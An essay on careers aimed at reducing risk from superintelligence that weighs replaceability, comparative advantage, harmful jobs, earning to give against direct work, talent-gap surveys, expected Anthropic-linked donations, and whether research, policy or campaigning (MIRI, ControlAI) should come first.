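Todd saw candidates make this mistake when 80,000 Hours was looking for a researcher. Several people held back because they thought they were replaceable. Rob Wiblin took the job and had to give up running the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement. A colleague at a research group then moved half his time to the Centre, and the group had to look for a new director. If only performance in the job mattered, the others were right to hold back, since Wiblin was probably better at it than they would have been,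 but his move also disrupted two other organisations.

In his 2017 talk, Todd followed such chains to their end. Amy frees Bob, who takes a job and frees someone else, and so on. The chain stops when somebody takes a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, or takes up the best opportunity that nobody had yet pursued. Either way, one more person is working on the problem, and people further up the chain may have moved to jobs that suit them better. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* turns this into a formula:

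Amy's impact = value of the job − value that would have arisen anyway + value of the work done by people she frees

An invented example shows how much the last term can matter. Amy would produce 100 units of good in the job or 50 elsewhere, and Bob would produce 80 in the job or 40 elsewhere. If Amy declines, there is a 70% chance that the employer hires Bob and a 30% chance that it leaves the post empty.

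| Amy's choice | Good done in the job | Bob's work elsewhere | Amy's work elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 100 | 40 | 0 | 140 |
| Decline | 0.7 × 80 = 56 | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | 50 | 118 |

Accepting the job produces 22 more units than declining it, far fewer than the 100 Amy seems to contribute. If her alternative were worth only 20 units, the gain would be 52.

The simple comparison would have given her the wrong answer. Under it, her contribution is 100 − 56 = 44 units, which is less than the 50 she could produce elsewhere, so she would turn the job down. The comparison leaves out the extra 28 units that Bob can be expected to produce elsewhere if she accepts.

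The result depends less on Bob's chance of getting the job than one might expect. Amy's gain is 10 if the employer would certainly hire him and 50 if it would certainly leave the post empty. Todd made the same point to Koehler, saying that the more replaceable someone is, the more certain they are to free somebody else.

What Bob does next matters more. If he finds nothing useful to do, Amy's gain of 22 becomes a loss of 6, and she should decline. Koehler raised this objection in 2020, when the movement had more willing people than good roles for them. Todd agreed that a shortage of roles makes people more replaceable, but noted that a displaced candidate can always take an ordinary job and donate. For Amy to break even, Bob's other work has to be worth about 9 units. A rejected senior engineer will probably find work worth that much, but someone rejected from a first fellowship may not.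 The figure of 40 for Bob's other work also has to include the effects of Bob displacing someone in turn, which Amy is unlikely to be able to trace.

The formula also assumes that Amy approves of what Bob does next. If his other option is safety research that she considers dangerous, freeing him to do it counts against taking the job.

Todd told Koehler that most people should not try to analyse their replaceability. A correction of about 50% is hard to work out, and it is small compared with the uncertainty about whether an organisation does any good. He would rather people considered how good the organisation is and how well they would do the job. How well they would do it already captures part of replaceability, since someone unusually good at a job is more likely to be better than the runner-up.

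### Comparative advantage in a community that coordinates

80,000 Hours calls it "single-player" thinking when you plan a career as though nobody else will react. You predict what everyone else will do and look for the best gap they leave. This works when the other people have different aims or will never notice your choice. It goes wrong among people who share a goal and adjust to one another, because they can often do better by swapping jobs.

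Todd illustrates this with a group that needs one person for research and one for outreach:

| Person | Value in research | Value in outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie | 2 | 1 |
| Dora | 10 | 2 |

Charlie is better at research than at outreach, and Dora is better than Charlie at both. If Charlie does research and Dora does outreach, they produce 4 units in total. If they swap, they produce 11. Moving from research to outreach lowers Charlie's output by only 1 unit, but would lower Dora's by 8. Charlie therefore has a comparative advantage in outreach and should do it, even though he is better at research.

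If Charlie were choosing alone, he would choose research. He would also choose it if he followed the rule of taking a job only if he is better at it than his replacement, since Dora is better than him at outreach too. 80,000 Hours recommends that members of a community think about how people could be spread across all the good jobs to achieve the most, then choose the job that moves the group towards that. Greg Lewis, a doctor, thought that AI might be the more important problem but went to work on pandemics, partly because the community had few people with medical training. Similarly, a good software engineer might do more good by running a charity's operations if the other candidate for that post could earn far more in finance and donate the money.

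This advice requires information that most people lack. Charlie needs to know how good Dora is at two jobs, whether she would switch, and what skills the community will have in several years. 80,000 Hours suggests asking hiring managers about one's relative strengths and checking surveys of which skills are scarce. The better a community coordinates, the more weight Todd would give to comparative advantage over personal fit. A newcomer who knows nobody in the field would therefore mostly go by fit.

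Critics have called effective altruism too individualistic to see what people could achieve together. In *Doing good together*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts one part of this criticism, that some of the best ways of doing good require people to coordinate, but rejects another, that people have to treat the group itself as an agent. The example supports her, since Charlie can work out for himself that he should do outreach, provided he takes Dora's response into account.

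### When the job does harm

The chance that someone else would have taken a job makes a good job look less worthwhile and a harmful one look less bad. Suppose a job does 100 units of harm whoever holds it, and Amy would donate enough of the salary to do 50 units of good. If the employer would otherwise certainly hire someone equally harmful who donates nothing, the harm will happen anyway, so Amy does 50 units of good overall by taking the job. If the chance of that is 70%, she adds 30 units of harm on average, for a net gain of 20 units. Below 50%, she does more harm than good.

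80,000 Hours first applied this reasoning to banking, and MacAskill extended it to an engineer at a petrochemical company. If she emits no more carbon than her replacement would have, nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people her donations help are better off. He argued that even the people harmed by climate change would want her to take it. He also pointed to Oskar Schindler, who made munitions for the Nazis, deliberately ran his factories badly, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

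MacAskill excluded "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing. *If you want to do the most good*, a post on an Oxford practical ethics blog, replies that replaceability itself doesn't rule these careers out, since someone else is usually willing to be a drug dealer too. MacAskill had said that morally sensitive people could hardly bring themselves to do such work, but the post answers that many people who do terrible things think of themselves as good. He had also said that such work would discredit their cause, to which the post answers that bankers were unpopular too after the financial crisis of 2008. It adds that donors can easily count the lives their money saves, while the harm they do at work is hard to measure and feels shared with others.

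In the comments, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested that replaceability can excuse jobs that contribute indirectly to harm, but not jobs that require serious violations of people's rights. The blogger replied with an example in which ten killers each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill on its own, yet what each does is plainly wrong. Chappell's limit still rules out the clearest cases, but it comes from a theory of rights, so a person has to decide whether the job seriously violates people's rights before asking who else would do it.

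Todd similarly argued in 2015 that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. Someone who cares only about consequences also has reasons to refuse a harmful job, because it can damage their character and reputation and encourage others to take similar work. Applicants who reason that someone else would take the job also help make that true, because the employer never has trouble filling the post if every qualified applicant reasons this way.

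80,000 Hours is now much more cautious about harmful jobs than it once was about banking. Its article *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which MacAskill co-wrote, advises against seriously harmful work in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem greater than the harm. It says people who expect enormous benefits have usually overestimated them, and a similar but less harmful job is often almost as good. As a rough guide, it suggests that benefits about 100 times the harm might justify such a job, though the figure could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 depending on one's moral views. Benefits two to five times the harm might be enough if the harm is a side effect and not the means of producing the benefits.

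The article applies this to a financier who earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 to a malaria charity. It estimates that the donations do over 50 times as much good as the average finance job does harm. That is less than 100 times, so the person still has to ask whether the work deceives or exploits anyone. Trading against wealthy investors who understand the risks probably passes, while selling people mortgages they can't afford does not.

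People use the same excuse for jobs at AI companies. A commenter on *Reducing catastrophic risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought it was weaker there than in oil or finance, because in a less explored field one researcher is more likely to make an advance that nobody else would have made. A researcher whose rare talent makes them hard to replace in safety work may be just as hard to replace in work that makes AI more powerful.

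## Is it better to donate or to work on the problem directly?

The first organised career advice for people worried about superintelligence was mostly about donating. Supporters of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, had an informal network for people who meant to earn money and give much of it away. The Existential Risk Reduction Career Network followed in 2010. On the Lifeboat Foundation's website, it invited people who wanted "a relatively well-paid job" and would donate a large share of their income to groups such as the Singularity Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Members would compare careers and help each other get hired. The organisers hoped that members' donations would eventually provide a substantial part of these groups' funding.

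Some readers of LessWrong had doubts about the informal network. One said that helping people into good jobs and then asking for a tenth of their income made the subject look even more like a cult, though they didn't personally mind. Another asked why supporters didn't invest in start-ups and give away the profits. Someone replied that even the best venture capitalists earn perhaps 30% a year, while a project that brought in new donors and researchers might plausibly return more than 50%.

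The Singularity Institute gave similar advice. In 80,000 Hours' *High impact interview 1*, the interviewer asked Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, whether a keen supporter should go into "professional philanthropy" (an early name for earning to give) or learn the skills the institute needed. Muehlhauser answered that organisations working on existential risk were limited mainly by funding, so jobs were scarce. He said a skilled person could usually reduce the risk more by going into finance or software and donating.

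Muehlhauser made an exception for extraordinary mathematicians. The institute wanted about nine people as gifted as the young John Conway, one of the most inventive mathematicians of the twentieth century, and hoped to find them among winners of the top student competitions. Muehlhauser wasn't sure that nine such people existed, but he thought a team of them might cost as little as $5 million a year. So the institute lacked both money for ordinary staff and people for its central task. Muehlhauser had a stake in this advice, since he ran one of the two organisations he recommended to donors.

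*How can I reduce existential risk from AI?*, a 2012 guide on LessWrong, gave a different reason for starting with money, which was that nobody yet knew what to do. It classed earning money as "meta-work", along with improving one's skills and building a community, because all of these would be useful whatever plan turned out to be best. Researchers disagreed about whether to speed up AI development or slow it down, and according to the guide, no group was known to be campaigning for regulation or a ban. A donor could save money and wait for better answers, while someone who trained for five years in one kind of research would have committed to an approach that might prove wrong.

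The guide also warned that people who do only meta-work for a while may well never do anything else. It suggested that they keep some connection with the goal by donating a small sum, such as $15 a month, to more direct efforts.

### Why the advice turned towards direct work

The case for donating weakened as richer donors arrived. In the 2020 conversation published by Koehler and colleagues, Todd recalled that 80,000 Hours at first paid its staff about £15,000 a year, so an extra $100,000 would have covered four more salaries. Then Open Philanthropy began making large grants, other billionaires took an interest, and some people who had earned to give did well enough to fund organisations themselves. By 2015 Todd wrote that many of the most pressing problems were short of people more than money.

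He calls a problem talent-constrained if a person would do more good by working on it than by earning to give and donating to it, and funding-constrained if donating would do more good. The comparison assumes that the person would be about equally good at both, as Koehler pointed out, and few people are.

Todd gave several reasons why a field with money might still lack people. Motivation is hard to buy, and he thought researchers who care about preventing a catastrophe choose more useful topics than those who merely find the subject interesting. Training takes years, so the supply of researchers lags behind funding, which matters more when there is less time to solve the problem. Many employers also pay their best researchers about the same as average ones, so an unusually good recruit is worth far more to them than the salary.

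His other argument was that motivated people can often find money outside the movement. Someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI can work in government, at a university or at an established foundation, whereas a donation of $100,000 pays for only one or two people. This argument is strong for a civil servant whose ordinary duties include AI policy, but weaker for someone whose project no existing institution wants to host.

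### How much money would an employer give up to keep a recent hire?

80,000 Hours tried to measure the shortage by surveying leaders of effective altruist organisations. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports answers from 38 people, most of whom responded at a leaders' meeting in California. 80,000 Hours asked them how much money they would need to receive that day to make up for a typical recent hire being unavailable to them or anyone else for three years. Its follow-up, *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), had 37 respondents and similar results.

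The *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* later separated two values that the earlier question had combined. It asked how much better hiring someone was than leaving the post empty, and how much better the first-choice candidate was than the second.

| Survey | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, median | $250,000 | $1 million |
| 2017, mean | $1.2 million | $7.6 million, or $3.6 million without one outlier |
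| 2018 | Several hundred thousand dollars | Over $1 million |
| 2024, compared with an empty post (mean) | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| 2024, compared with the second choice (mean) | $88,737 | $455,278 |

Leaders also rated how far a lack of talent and a lack of funding held their organisations back, on a scale from 0 to 4. Lack of talent averaged 2.5 in 2017 and 2.8 in 2018, while lack of funding averaged 1.2 and 1.5. The median leader in 2017 thought that doubling the organisation's funding would still let it do 28% more good over three years, compared with 40% more from doubling its pool of applicants.

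80,000 Hours inferred from the 2017 figures that many staff were having much more impact than they could have had by earning to give. That inference depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. The mean value of a junior hire, spread over three years, was $400,000 a year, which few people could donate. The median was about $83,000 a year, which a successful trader or software engineer could donate. The case for direct work was much stronger for senior staff, whose median value was about $333,000 a year.

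80,000 Hours listed serious weaknesses in the method. Many people probably answered quickly, from gut feeling, and several gave a fraction where they meant a multiple on one of the harder questions. A recent hire has already passed the selection process and learned the job, so losing that person does more harm than failing to gain a new one. The samples also covered organisations that work on animals and global poverty as well as AI, so they are weak evidence about AI safety in particular.

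A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the question because no employer ever has to make the choice it describes. The commenter doubted that answers to a confusing hypothetical would help anyone make a decision, and suggested asking employers to rate how hard it is to hire on a simple scale.

80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) gives four possible explanations for the high figures: the estimates may be wrong, people may differ greatly in how productive they are in the same role, keeping someone avoids another hiring round, and the organisations may find it easy to raise money. If the last is true, measuring people in dollars has a further problem, because a large figure partly reflects how little an extra dollar is worth to the employer. Suppose a hire does 100 units of good and an extra $1,000 does one unit, so the hire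 is worth $100,000. If a billionaire then gives the organisation so much that another $1,000 does only a tenth of a unit, the same hire is worth $1 million without being any more productive.

The 2024 survey is more useful than its predecessors to someone deciding whether to apply for a job. In it, the first-choice candidate's advantage over the second was worth only about a third as much as filling an empty post, for both junior and senior jobs. An applicant who would displace a good runner-up should start from the smaller figure, then add the value of whatever the runner-up would do instead.

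### How can a field lack talent and reject most applicants?

The surveys puzzled people who had been looking for these jobs. In 2018 a commenter on *Survey of EA org leaders*, the forum version of that year's results, called it the "EA talent paradox" that effective altruist organisations said they needed talent while many effective altruists couldn't get hired by them. They also asked why 80,000 Hours was still so negative about earning to give. A later forum post, *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* on their hires, acknowledged that the figures were hard to reconcile with applicants' experience. The organisations had hired only about 30 to 50 people in the past year, and they sometimes turned away candidates who seemed qualified.

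When Open Philanthropy looked for research analysts in 2018, more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed to share its aims, according to Muehlhauser, who had moved there from the Singularity Institute. Todd reported that the foundation gave about 12 of them a trial lasting months and hired five. He concluded that it still lacked talent, because a foundation with billions of dollars would have hired more people if more of them had been ready to do the research. Many readers concluded the opposite. Todd admitted that he didn't know the foundation's reasons, and that training people takes a lot of resources. Perhaps several of the other seven would have become good analysts if someone had had time to teach them.

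A shortage of managers can produce the same pattern. Imagine a research group with plenty of money but only one senior scientist, who can supervise four junior researchers. Two hundred people apply for the four places, so the group turns away 196. Another promising graduate would add very little, because the group could already hire someone almost as good. A second senior scientist would open four more places, and the group might truthfully say that it would give up a million dollars to get one. The talent it lacks is the ability to supervise researchers, which the applicants don't have.

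By 2020 Todd thought the movement had reached this stage. New graduates with no special training were finding it, if anything, harder to get a job than in 2016. The movement was short of specialists who could start work at once and managers who could train others. 80,000 Hours had already said, in a note added to its surveys in April 2019, that its talk of "talent gaps" had caused confusion and that naming the particular skills a problem needs was much more useful.

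A list of skills in demand helps only if it stays accurate long enough for people to learn them. In 2016 effective altruist organisations badly wanted web developers and engineers. A year later, leaders hardly mentioned either. Operations, the work of running an organisation's hiring, offices and budgets, went from 23 mentions in 2017 to 41 in 2018, when it ranked first. Philosophers were at the bottom both times because the movement already had so many. Someone who spends three years retraining to fill a reported gap may find that others have filled it first, so it is safer to choose a skill useful in several fields.

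The figures for the value of a hire and the rejection rates are therefore compatible, but they are relevant to different readers. An experienced research manager can take the surveys as a reason to apply. For a new graduate who has already been rejected several times, those rejections are better evidence of their own prospects than an average over other people's jobs, and earning to give may be a better plan than another year of applications.

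### The money from Anthropic

Staff at AI companies may now become the largest donors the field has ever had. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after an offering at $83 a share, which raised about $93.5 billion before costs (Anthropic, 2026) and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day but fell below the offer price in early trading on 24 November (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels*, 2026). By the close on 4 December they had recovered to $91.88 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026).

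Canelakes (2026) explains in *'Voluntary, revocable'* where the donations would come from. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a share donation scheme. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. It has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their holdings. Most of the estimates below originally came from the news site TechCrunch or the Associated Press, and the table converts them all to the price on 4 December.

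| Source | Approximate value | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|
| Shares pledged by staff | $22 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The company's matching shares | $51 billion | Depends on the staff's pledges |
| Public Benefit Fund | $78 billion | No timetable yet |
| Co-founders' pledges | $124 billion | Up to a year after the offering for most of their shares |

Little of this money has reached a working charity, and some may never reach one. Anthropic's filing describes the co-founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force. Staff can put shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money already set aside for charity but have no deadline for paying it out. Each $10 fall in the share price would reduce the combined total of the table's first three rows by about $16 billion.

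It is also unclear how much will go to reducing the risk from superintelligence. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to keep its safety research in-house and use the fund for other kinds of giving, possibly including help with AI's effects on jobs. The fund's shares are not to pay for lobbying or political donations. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities that fight poverty or study the welfare of wild animals are preparing for donations from the company's 5,300 employees, whose priorities are mostly unknown.

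Even a small share of this money would be a lot for AI safety. If 5% of the staff's pledged shares and the company's match went to technical safety research, that would be about $3.7 billion. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. It granted about $140 million for technical AI safety in 2025, so $3.7 billion would fund about 26 years of grants at that rate.

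Somebody would have to decide which projects deserved the money. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three people investigating grants, each responsible for about $47 million a year. At that rate, spending $3.7 billion over five years would take about 16 people. Julian Hazell, who works there, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. He also reported that the team's grants, which totaled $40 million in 2024, had since grown almost in proportion to its staff, while each dollar did about as much good as before. If he is right, good projects had been going unfunded because nobody had time to assess them, and a skilled grantmaker could do far more good than a typical donor.

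It would still be rash to leave a secure job because of money that hasn't arrived. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, and its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's biggest backers, later went to prison for fraud. One effective altruist recalled on the movement's forum that many people had given up earning to give to start AI safety organisations with FTX's money. A few months later the money was gone, and more people were competing for about as much funding as before. Anthropic is a very different company, with real revenue and a public share price, but a new organisation that relies on donations from Anthropic's staff still depends on one volatile stock and on what a few thousand people decide to do with their shares.

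### Who should still earn to give?

In June 2026, 80,000 Hours still listed earning to give, but under "Other top paths" rather than with the careers focused on AI. That ranking makes sense if a worried person's donations would go to the same projects as Anthropic's. An extra $50,000 for mainstream safety research will matter less if billions of dollars arrive for the same purpose.

An individual's donation will matter more to groups that the large donors can't or won't fund. In early 2025 Todd estimated that over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's funds. By then Good Ventures had stopped supporting several kinds of work, including that of organisations linked to the rationalist community, such as MIRI, and of many right-leaning think tanks. As a private foundation, it can't pay for election campaigns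 and can fund little lobbying. An individual donor faces few of these limits. Someone who wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence also has reason to doubt that people who own shares in an AI company will pay for a campaign to do so.

Coefficient Giving has estimated that the AI safety projects it recommends to other donors typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as the last ones it funds with Good Ventures' money. Before the offering, organisations in the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* said they could productively spend another $86 million in total over the following year, with a median of $5 million per organisation.

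An engineer who can donate $100,000 a year for three years would give $300,000 in total. If the 2024 figures for the value of a hire also cover three years' work, donating would do slightly more good than taking a junior job that would otherwise stay empty, and over three times as much as taking one that would otherwise go to a good runner-up, ignoring what the runner-up does next. Taking a senior job would do more good than donating, even with a good runner-up, because the engineer's advantage over that person would be worth about $455,000. But if the engineer knew of a neglected group that could do twice as much good with each dollar, the donations would be worth $600,000, more than that advantage. Donations would have to do nearly five times as much good per dollar to match a senior job that nobody else could fill.

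## Should research, policy or public campaigning come first?

Advice about which kind of work to do or fund differs mainly because people disagree about what is most lacking. Supporters of research think nobody understands how to make a superintelligent system safe. Supporters of policy work think officials lack the expertise and detailed proposals needed to control the development of superintelligence. Campaigners think politicians and voters don't yet care enough to act, so good research and proposals will go unused.

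### The case for research

In 2015, research was the standard recommendation. 80,000 Hours reported that some organisations, especially those with close ties to universities, found it harder to identify researchers they wanted than to raise money. It warned that this change was recent and might reverse. For technical work, it wanted people who could do well in a top-20 graduate programme in computer science or mathematics, but it also saw room for economists, philosophers and historians. Anyone who later left the field would have good options in the technology industry.

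The advice suited a time when few officials had heard of the problem. Some of what 80,000 Hours then called "strategic research" would now count as AI governance.

A researcher can lower the risk by finding a way to build a safe system, or a reliable test for a dangerous one, that the leading companies then use. One good result can spread easily to every company. The main worry is that it will come too late. AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves, which could help safety work catch up or leave it further behind.

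Supporters of research reply that political work can't replace it. A government that wants to halt dangerous projects has to know which ones are dangerous, and a temporary halt helps only if somebody uses the time to do research.

### Why MIRI moved away from research

MIRI had worked on the technical problem for longer than almost anyone when it gave the work second place. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI described a history with several earlier changes of direction:

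| Period | Main effort |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Building smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality |
| From about 2003 | Working out how to make such AI safe, after Yudkowsky decided that the assumption was wrong |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Building communities concerned with existential risk and clear thinking, including the rationalist community |
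| From 2013 | Mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason |
| 2017 to 2020 | Safety research that relied more on engineering |
| 2021 to 2022 | Looking for a better plan, with some research continuing |
| From 2023 | Policy and public communication, with less research |

At the end of 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI thought most other safety researchers were avoiding the central difficulty or assuming it away. Then GPT-4 impressed some MIRI staff more than they expected, which suggested there was less time left.

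Politicians and the public, however, were more receptive than MIRI had expected. In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. That year, the majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking attendees how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI decided to aim for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project if they later chose to.

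"Policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us," MIRI wrote, but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. This argument should persuade only people who share MIRI's low opinion of safety research. Someone who gave research a 30% chance of success could accept everything MIRI said about politics and still become a researcher.

One staff member dissented in the same document. They thought MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term was still research, and that it should do more research that helps regulators, such as work on safety standards. Over the next one to three years, they also expected persuading decision-makers at AI companies to achieve more than regulation.

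A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research. Nobody can count the people who were put off, but the field's training programmes still mostly produce researchers.

MIRI now has enough money to test its strategy. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and budgeted about $8 million for 2026, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, mostly governance research. It had about seven full-time communications staff and still supported a small amount of technical safety research.

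MIRI's winter fundraiser brought in $3.4 million from about 350 donors and a matching grant, well short of its $6 million target. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Moskovitz's fortune also pays for Good Ventures, which had earlier stopped funding groups like MIRI. The three sums together would cover about two years of work.

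The clearest result so far is Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list in 2025. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI acknowledged that it didn't yet know how much action would follow. In a discussion of the fundraiser, MIRI also conceded that its track record was a poor guide to new kinds of projects.

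### The case for government expertise

An expert in technical governance might work out how inspectors could check what a data centre's chips are doing, then turn the answer into a clause that a legislator can use. A minister facing an emergency can't wait two years for that work. MIRI's governance team began with broad questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the relevant chips, and has since drafted an international agreement. It now wants to prepare smaller packages that a sympathetic politician could take up immediately.

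In 2025, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who tells software engineers not to work at AI companies claimed that the most urgent and neglected problems are in policy and technical governance. The writer wanted capable people to have concrete proposals ready when an opportunity arises.

The case for treating AI governance work as urgent is that preparation has to come before the crisis. The case that it is neglected is more mixed, because many people want to do this work and few can. The IAPS fellowship has far more applicants than places, and AIGI, an AI governance group at Oxford, welcomed seven doctoral students in technical governance in one recent intake. Employers and funders may be neglecting the field, but applicants aren't, so it mostly lacks people with rarer skills, such as engineers who understand chips and can write for legislators.

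The most serious doubt about this work is that a good proposal may go unused for years if nobody in power wants it. The forum writer replies that many policymakers express concern in private, most Americans support regulating AI, and a crisis can quickly change what governments are willing to do. That is a reason to prepare proposals, but it leaves the timing to chance, while campaigners want to create the demand for them.

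### The case for campaigning

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, meets as many lawmakers as it can to explain the risk of extinction and ask them to take a public position. ControlAI (2026) expects informed lawmakers to pass national bans. Once enough countries have bans, it expects them to form a coalition that can enforce an international ban through inspections and sanctions. It reported fewer than 15 staff for 2025, and by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices.

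ControlAI's British campaign gives the best evidence of what one campaigner can do. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, counts 125 signatories to ControlAI's statement after 16 months, including members of the devolved legislatures. About three staff did the work, starting with no contacts in Parliament, and they gained about 30 signatures per person per year. Nearly half of the politicians they met who had not already supported the campaign then signed.

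The co-authors compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged its recruitment at or near the fastest. They belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, a conflict of interest they disclose. Their own figures look less striking if one counts only members of the House of Commons:

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
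|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | About 35 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 1 year | 87 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 | 10–20 |

On this measure ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two, but it had the hardest subject. Before its campaign, only one sitting legislator in the world had signed a statement on extinction from AI, whereas 61% of the British public already wanted an EU referendum when the People's Pledge began. The comparison suggests that ControlAI is a competent campaign with an unfamiliar cause. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that briefings are an unusually efficient way to win support.

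The value of the signatures is also unclear. The British statement describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security but calls only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", so a politician can sign it without supporting a ban.

Supporters can answer that modest commitments sometimes lead to laws. Signing up to the Big Ask was easy for an MP, yet the government included a climate bill in its programme 18 months after the campaign's launch, and the bill became law in 2008. The campaign also had over a hundred staff, a coalition of more than 100 organisations and some 200,000 people writing to their MPs.

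ControlAI's campaign has also started to produce legislative proposals. In March 2026, MPs from several parties proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, which ControlAI had helped to draft. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, much like MIRI's off switch. It needed both a politician willing to propose it and someone who could write it. The House of Commons had not considered it by early May.

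### Safety progress and capability restraint

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for both "safety progress", which means learning how to make advanced AI systems safe, and "capability restraint", which means slowing or halting their development, preferably through an enforceable global agreement. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he writes that restraint of some kind is extremely important but shouldn't be the only goal, because many proposals for restraint are meant to buy time for safety progress. A very long or indefinite pause might not need safety progress, but he doesn't want to rely entirely on getting one. He made this argument while defending his move to an AI company, so he had a personal interest in safety work there being valuable.

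A simple model shows how the two depend on each other. Let *s* be the chance of a long slowdown, *a* the chance of solving the safety problem if there is one, and *b* the chance of solving it during a race. Then:

Chance of success = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

As an invented example, say the chance of a slowdown (*s*) is 10%, and the chance of success is 60% with a slowdown (*a*) and 20% in a race (*b*). The overall chance of success is then 24%. Raising *s* by one percentage point adds 0.4 points to that total, because success is 40 points more likely with a slowdown. Raising *b* by one point adds 0.9 points, because the chance of a race is 90%. With these values, a campaigner has to raise *s* by a little over twice as many points as a researcher raises *b* to do the same good.

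If the safety problem were easier and *b* were 55%, the campaigner would have to shift the chance of a slowdown 18 times as far, because a slowdown would improve the odds only slightly. Someone as pessimistic as MIRI would answer that researchers can hardly change *b*. In that case, even a slight increase in the chance of a slowdown is worth more than their work.

The model also supports Carlsmith's point about buying time. If nobody makes progress during the slowdown, *a* is no higher than *b*, and the slowdown only delays the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares instead want people to use the time to enhance human intelligence first, then leave the safety problem to whoever is smarter afterwards. One commenter on MIRI's update thought serious enhancement was many decades away and extremely dangerous AI perhaps only a few years away. If so, Yudkowsky and Soares's plan needs a halt that lasts for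 generations.

Much of the disagreement over careers comes down to how hard people think the safety problem is and whether they think governments can slow AI development:

| | A slowdown looks achievable | A slowdown looks out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Safety looks solvable within years | Do research, with enough policy work to give companies time to use it | Do research that companies can adopt quickly, and push for compulsory tests |
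| Safety looks decades away | Campaign for a halt and design the agreement | Try to make a halt achievable, or look for an unlikely breakthrough |

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI was in the lower right-hand cell. It moved towards the lower left when public reactions gave it some hope of a halt. Carlsmith isn't sure enough of either answer to choose one cell. That uncertainty is a good reason for a community to spread its people across several kinds of work. An individual can still specialise, and personal fit may well be the deciding factor when the value of each option is this uncertain.

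### Quiet advice or open campaigning?

People who want governments to act also disagree about how to persuade them. Some experts advise officials quietly, supplying evidence and avoiding public confrontation, hoping to be asked for help again. MIRI's dissenting staff member preferred a similar approach, making strong technical arguments to government science advisers instead of philosophical ones to the public. One supporter of MIRI's new strategy thought Yudkowsky's *TIME* article hadn't sounded professional enough.

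MIRI chose to be blunt, writing in its 2024 communications strategy that it wanted to "shatter" the range of opinions that people consider respectable, because shifting it would not be enough. Its main audience was still policymakers. ControlAI is equally direct and says that when it started, virtually nobody was telling lawmakers about the risk of extinction. If that is right, years of quieter advice had left out the risk that people worried about superintelligence cared about most.

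Private advisers also face a lot of competition for ministers' time. In the 15 months to the end of 2025, according to lgonza's comparison, British ministers held at least 530 documented AI-related meetings with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, Google and Google DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone from outside the industry had 28 combined. Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet large companies, and the figures don't show what anyone said. Still, one more private adviser won't do much to change that balance. Campaigners can reach backbenchers and voters, to whom the companies give less attention.

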